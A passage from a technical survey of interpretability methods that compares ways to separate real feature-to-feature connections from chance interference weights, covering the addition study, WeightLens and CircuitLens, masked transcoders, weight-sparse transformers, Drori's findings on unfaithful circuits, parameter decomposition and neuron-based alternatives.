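| Raw weights between the features of one domain | Prompts from that domain | Far fewer chance connections | Still missing |
| Unusually large weights, checked on single tokens | Single tokens, no corpus | The check rejects many false inputs | Context-dependent features get no description |
| Transcoders trained with few connections | Training text | Training removes most connections | Attention patterns come from the original model |
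| Language models trained with few weights | Training text | Most connections don't exist | Attention layers are sparse too |
| Units made from the model's own parameters | Training text | Probably remains | The units cover attention layers |

### The addition study

Ameisen and colleagues kept the raw virtual weights but used only features involved in one task, adding two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could run the model on all of them, and they kept the features active on at least 10. Their interactive display for the 18-layer model contains 2,931 features, and the virtual weights between them form a readable graph.

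Having every possible problem makes the features easier to read, because a researcher can plot a feature's activity on a 100 × 100 grid, with one axis for each number. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line. The plots make it easy to see which connections make sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 should have a positive weight to a feature for sums ending in 5.

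The restriction also removes most chance connections, because 2,931 features form at most 4.3 million pairs, while 10 million features form about 50 trillion. In the earlier example, about 287,000 of a trillion interference weights exceeded a threshold of 0.25. Among 4.3 million weights with the same distribution, about one would exceed it.

Here the data determines which features appear but does not change the weights between them. This helps with inhibitory connections, because a negative weight that always silences its target stays in the graph as long as the two features are each active on at least ten prompts. The disadvantage is that some unused connections also stay. For example, two unrelated features that are each active on 10 of the 10,000 prompts would probably never be active on the same prompt.

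The graph also omits whatever the features do outside addition. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in journal citations, where the model had to work out a year of publication. The graph leaves out that feature's connections to features that are never active on plain sums. Other domains would need their own prompts, and few have a complete list of cases like the one for addition.

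The restriction also does not restore the influence of attention. In "36+59=", for example, attention heads have to carry information about the two numbers to the last token.

### Checking large weights on single tokens

WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, works in any domain and needs no text corpus. It goes through the model layer by layer and describes each transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it:

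1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embeddings of all tokens, and keep the tokens whose weights are outliers. The threshold is 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2 Small and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. Compute the virtual weights from the features in every earlier layer, and keep those beyond 3 standard deviations. The tokens that describe these earlier features become candidates too.
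3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and keep the token only if the feature activates.

The thresholds alone would let a lot of interference through. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If their weights to a target followed a normal distribution, about 22 features in each layer would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean by chance, so a target in layer 20 would have over 400 accidental inputs. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma responds to insects that live on plants, but its strongest inputs include a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The forward pass in step 3 is important because it filters out such unrelated inputs.

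The earlier example of the "all" feature shows why step 2 is useful. Its largest direct weights were from unrelated tokens such as "Penh", but it also has a very strong virtual weight from another "all" feature in layer 18, whose largest token weights are from "All", "all" and "ALL". This connection also appears in the attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", where it contributes 8.03. The embedding of "all" contributes slightly more, 8.91, although "all" is not among the tokens with the largest direct weights. This may be because the graph includes paths through attention heads. Golimblevskaia and colleagues can't guarantee that the connection from layer 18 matters in every context that contains "all".

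The single-token check can also reject a sensible connection. For the Python plotting feature described earlier, it accepts "receptor", which activates the feature, but rejects "plots" and "plotted", so the resulting description misses the feature's main subject. Such failures are common in the middle layers, where many features respond only in specific contexts. Overall, WeightLens found a valid description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama.

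The team compared these descriptions with two sets that language models had written from texts on which the features were active. One came from a method that samples strong activations, and the other from the public website Neuronpedia. A language model helped to score about 250 features per layer on four measures:

- **Clarity:** whether texts written from the description activate the feature.
- **Responsiveness:** whether the feature is more active on texts that match the description than on others.
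- **Purity:** whether it is active only on matching texts.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature changes how often the concept appears in the model's output.

The averages over the ten Gemma layers tested are:

| | WeightLens | Strong activations | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

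WeightLens scores higher on clarity and lower on purity, probably because a list of tokens is specific but leaves out the contexts that also activate the feature. All three methods score close to zero on faithfulness. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that changing a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect because the model is so redundant.

CircuitLens, the same team's method for context-dependent features, does use a dataset, sampling 100 examples for each feature from 24 million tokens. For each example, it calculates how much every earlier token contributed through each attention head, then hides all tokens except the one that activated the feature and those with unusually large contributions. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma is active on words that seem unrelated. With the other tokens hidden, words like "the", "this", "former" and "latter" stand out, which suggests the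 feature responds to things the text has already mentioned.

CircuitLens then groups examples in which similar features and heads contributed, and a language model describes each group. Its average clarity was 0.43 with 24 million tokens, which matched the method based on strong activations with 2.3 billion. On the larger dataset, CircuitLens reached 0.62. Caching the activations for the smaller dataset took about 5 hours on one A100 GPU, and analysing 1,000 features took about 8 more. CircuitLens accounts for attention by tracing one example at a time, so it describes features better but doesn't give a fixed weight between two features.

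### Transcoders with few connections

Interference would matter less if most features had no connection at all. Jacob Drori tries to achieve this in the LessWrong post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*. He trains cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, together with a mask $M_{ij}$ that switches each virtual weight on or off. In simplified form, the activation of target $j$ is

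$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i M_{ij} V_{ij}\, a_i\Big), \qquad M_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Training learns a number for each pair of features and switches the connection on if the number is positive. A penalty pushes the masks towards zero, so a connection survives only if it improves the reconstruction enough. Another term in the loss keeps the masked transcoders close to ordinary ones that read the model's real activations, because the masked version might otherwise learn a different way to produce the same outputs.

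The mask is the same on every input, so the result is a global description. Drori expects training to mask out connections between features that never coactivate. Unlike TWERA, the method can keep a strong negative weight that always silences its target, because removing the weight would make the target activate when it shouldn't.

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70m, a model with six layers. The reconstruction error fell as he allowed more connections. He then examined a version in which the typical feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many features and connections were interpretable, such as a feature for capitalised words after "of", which had 169 inputs. Others had no clear pattern. Drori doubts that these connections give much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, though he did not compare the two. He expects clear benefits only with fewer than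 about 20 connections per feature.

The reconstruction error also stayed high, and many features never activated. Transcoders trained without masks had a similar number of inactive features, so part of the problem lies in the basic training setup. Transcoders also often split a concept into many narrow features. A target that responds to animals may then need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" features, when one "animal" feature would have been enough.

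Memory would be a problem in larger models, because the masks need an entry for every pair of features. Drori suggests using coactivation statistics to choose about 1,000 candidate connections for each feature and training masks only for those. Coactivation would then influence which connections exist, but not their weights.

The masked transcoders still take their attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model. To explain why a head attended to a particular token, a researcher would need another method, such as attributing attention scores to pairs of features.

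### Language models with few weights

Another option is to make the language model itself sparse, so that no transcoder is needed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

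A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. The virtual weight between two neurons in different layers is exactly zero unless the earlier neuron writes to a dimension that the later one reads. If each neuron reads from 3 of 2,000 dimensions and writes to 3, all chosen at random, less than half a percent of pairs have a non-zero virtual weight.

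Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the task loss below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with a similar training loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another activates positively on double marks and negatively on single marks. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. This explanation includes why the head attends where it does, which a list of residual-direct weights does not.

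The team also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the model should fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, which is good evidence that the circuit describes a real mechanism in the model.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar capability, both in training and in use. Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but increases the training loss. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

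Leo Gao argues in a separate post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure that no interference weights remain. This may be too strong, because a limit on the number of weights discourages useless connections but does not guarantee that every remaining weight lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues also report that some concepts are still spread over several neurons that have other roles too.

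Most of these circuits also depend on data from a particular task, as the graph in the addition study does. In the circuit for quotation marks, four components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and only nine belong to the circuit. The team thinks it might be possible to find this circuit without task data, but probably not the one for brackets. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses an automated pipeline to test whether individual weights can be understood on all the training data rather than on one task.

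To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary but suggest that such pairs of models could help researchers study interference weights.

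### Small circuits can be unfaithful

In February 2026, Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* questioned the evidence from small circuits. He trained two-layer models on short stories and largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of his three tasks. He also found that a circuit can be small, readable and accurate without working the way the full model does.

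One task was to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these, a circuit can be right either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't match the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. But when Drori repeated the extraction 100 times with different random seeds, many of the circuits followed the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences.

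Drori found other signs of unfaithfulness:

- He extracted a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.
- In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to all tokens, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive on everything except names.
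- Some nodes had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One distinguished questions from statements only after the rest of the model had been removed.

Normalisation can make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose the final residual stream has a length of 10, with a component of 5 in the direction of the correct answer. Dividing by the length gives 0.5. If a circuit keeps only 1 of those 5 units but the length falls to 2, the result is still 0.5, even though most of the support for the answer is gone. When Drori froze the normalisation denominators at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing them made one model's circuits work better on new sentences but made another's worse.

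These results are evidence against the circuit extraction method, not against training models with few weights. Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. He thinks using the average may be more faithful, though it produced circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

A low loss after removing connections therefore does not show that the remaining ones work as they did before. This risk was probably smaller in the pruning experiment on the one-layer model, because the team removed weights in a fixed order instead of searching for the selection with the lowest loss. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for a similar reason, but says someone should check this.

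### Units made from the model's own parameters

In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition described a similar problem. If two parts of a model contribute +3 and −3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one alters it. Because of such cancellations, a search for small circuits can discard parts that matter. The commenter recommended removing whichever combination of the discarded parts does the most damage, since a faithful circuit should work whether or not the rest of the model is present.

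Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this test into the way they find their units. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$, and the remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. The goal of training is that only a few parts matter on any input, so the model's output should hardly change when the others are partly or fully removed, in any combination. There are too many combinations to test, so the method tries random ones and searches for the most damaging.

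These units come from the model's own parameters, which avoids some of the uncertainty about whether a transcoder computes things the way the model does. The method also applies to attention layers, where it finds parts that span several heads. Braun and colleagues used it on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that it balances the number of active units against output accuracy better than transcoders do, with similar interpretability. They also rewrote the part of the model involved in predicting emoticons, with predictable results.

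*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that even perfect units have to communicate through a narrow residual stream, so interference should still occur. Better units could reduce the number of connections needed to describe a computation, but a researcher would still have to separate the useful connections from the accidental ones.

### Neurons instead of transcoder features

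The model's own neurons are a simpler alternative. Most researchers turned away from them because they are polysemantic, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. To assess how much transcoders add, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines 13 public transcoders and finds that many of their features are close copies of individual neurons, with nearly the same encoder and decoder directions. In late layers, these copies account for about half of all feature activations.

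The features that don't copy neurons seem less closely tied to the model. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the team compared how small changes to the input affect the output of the transcoder and of the real MLP. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone, but only 0.05 for all other features. The team also trained transcoders twice with different random seeds. In the largest transcoder, which had about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the second run. That is close to the MLP's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

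Besides interference and context, the random seed may also make virtual weights misleading. If a feature's directions depend on the seed, so do its virtual weights, and a different training run could produce a different list of connections for the same model. Cross-layer transcoders may have a further problem. In two small ones, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be the least like neurons, which the team takes as preliminary evidence that such cross-layer connections don't match the original model's computation.

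Using neurons also reduces the number of possible connections. Two layers with 20,480 units each have about 420 million virtual weights between them, compared with a trillion for layers with a million features each. But transcoders represent some specific concepts better. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at high activations, but harder to interpret at lower ones.

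A researcher who wants to keep using transcoders could train two with different seeds and study only the virtual weights between features that appear in both. This would take much less computation than training the language model twice, which the earlier comparison of seeds requires. However, it would not remove interference, and it could leave out a lot, since features with a match in the second run account for only 13.7% of activations in the million-feature transcoder.
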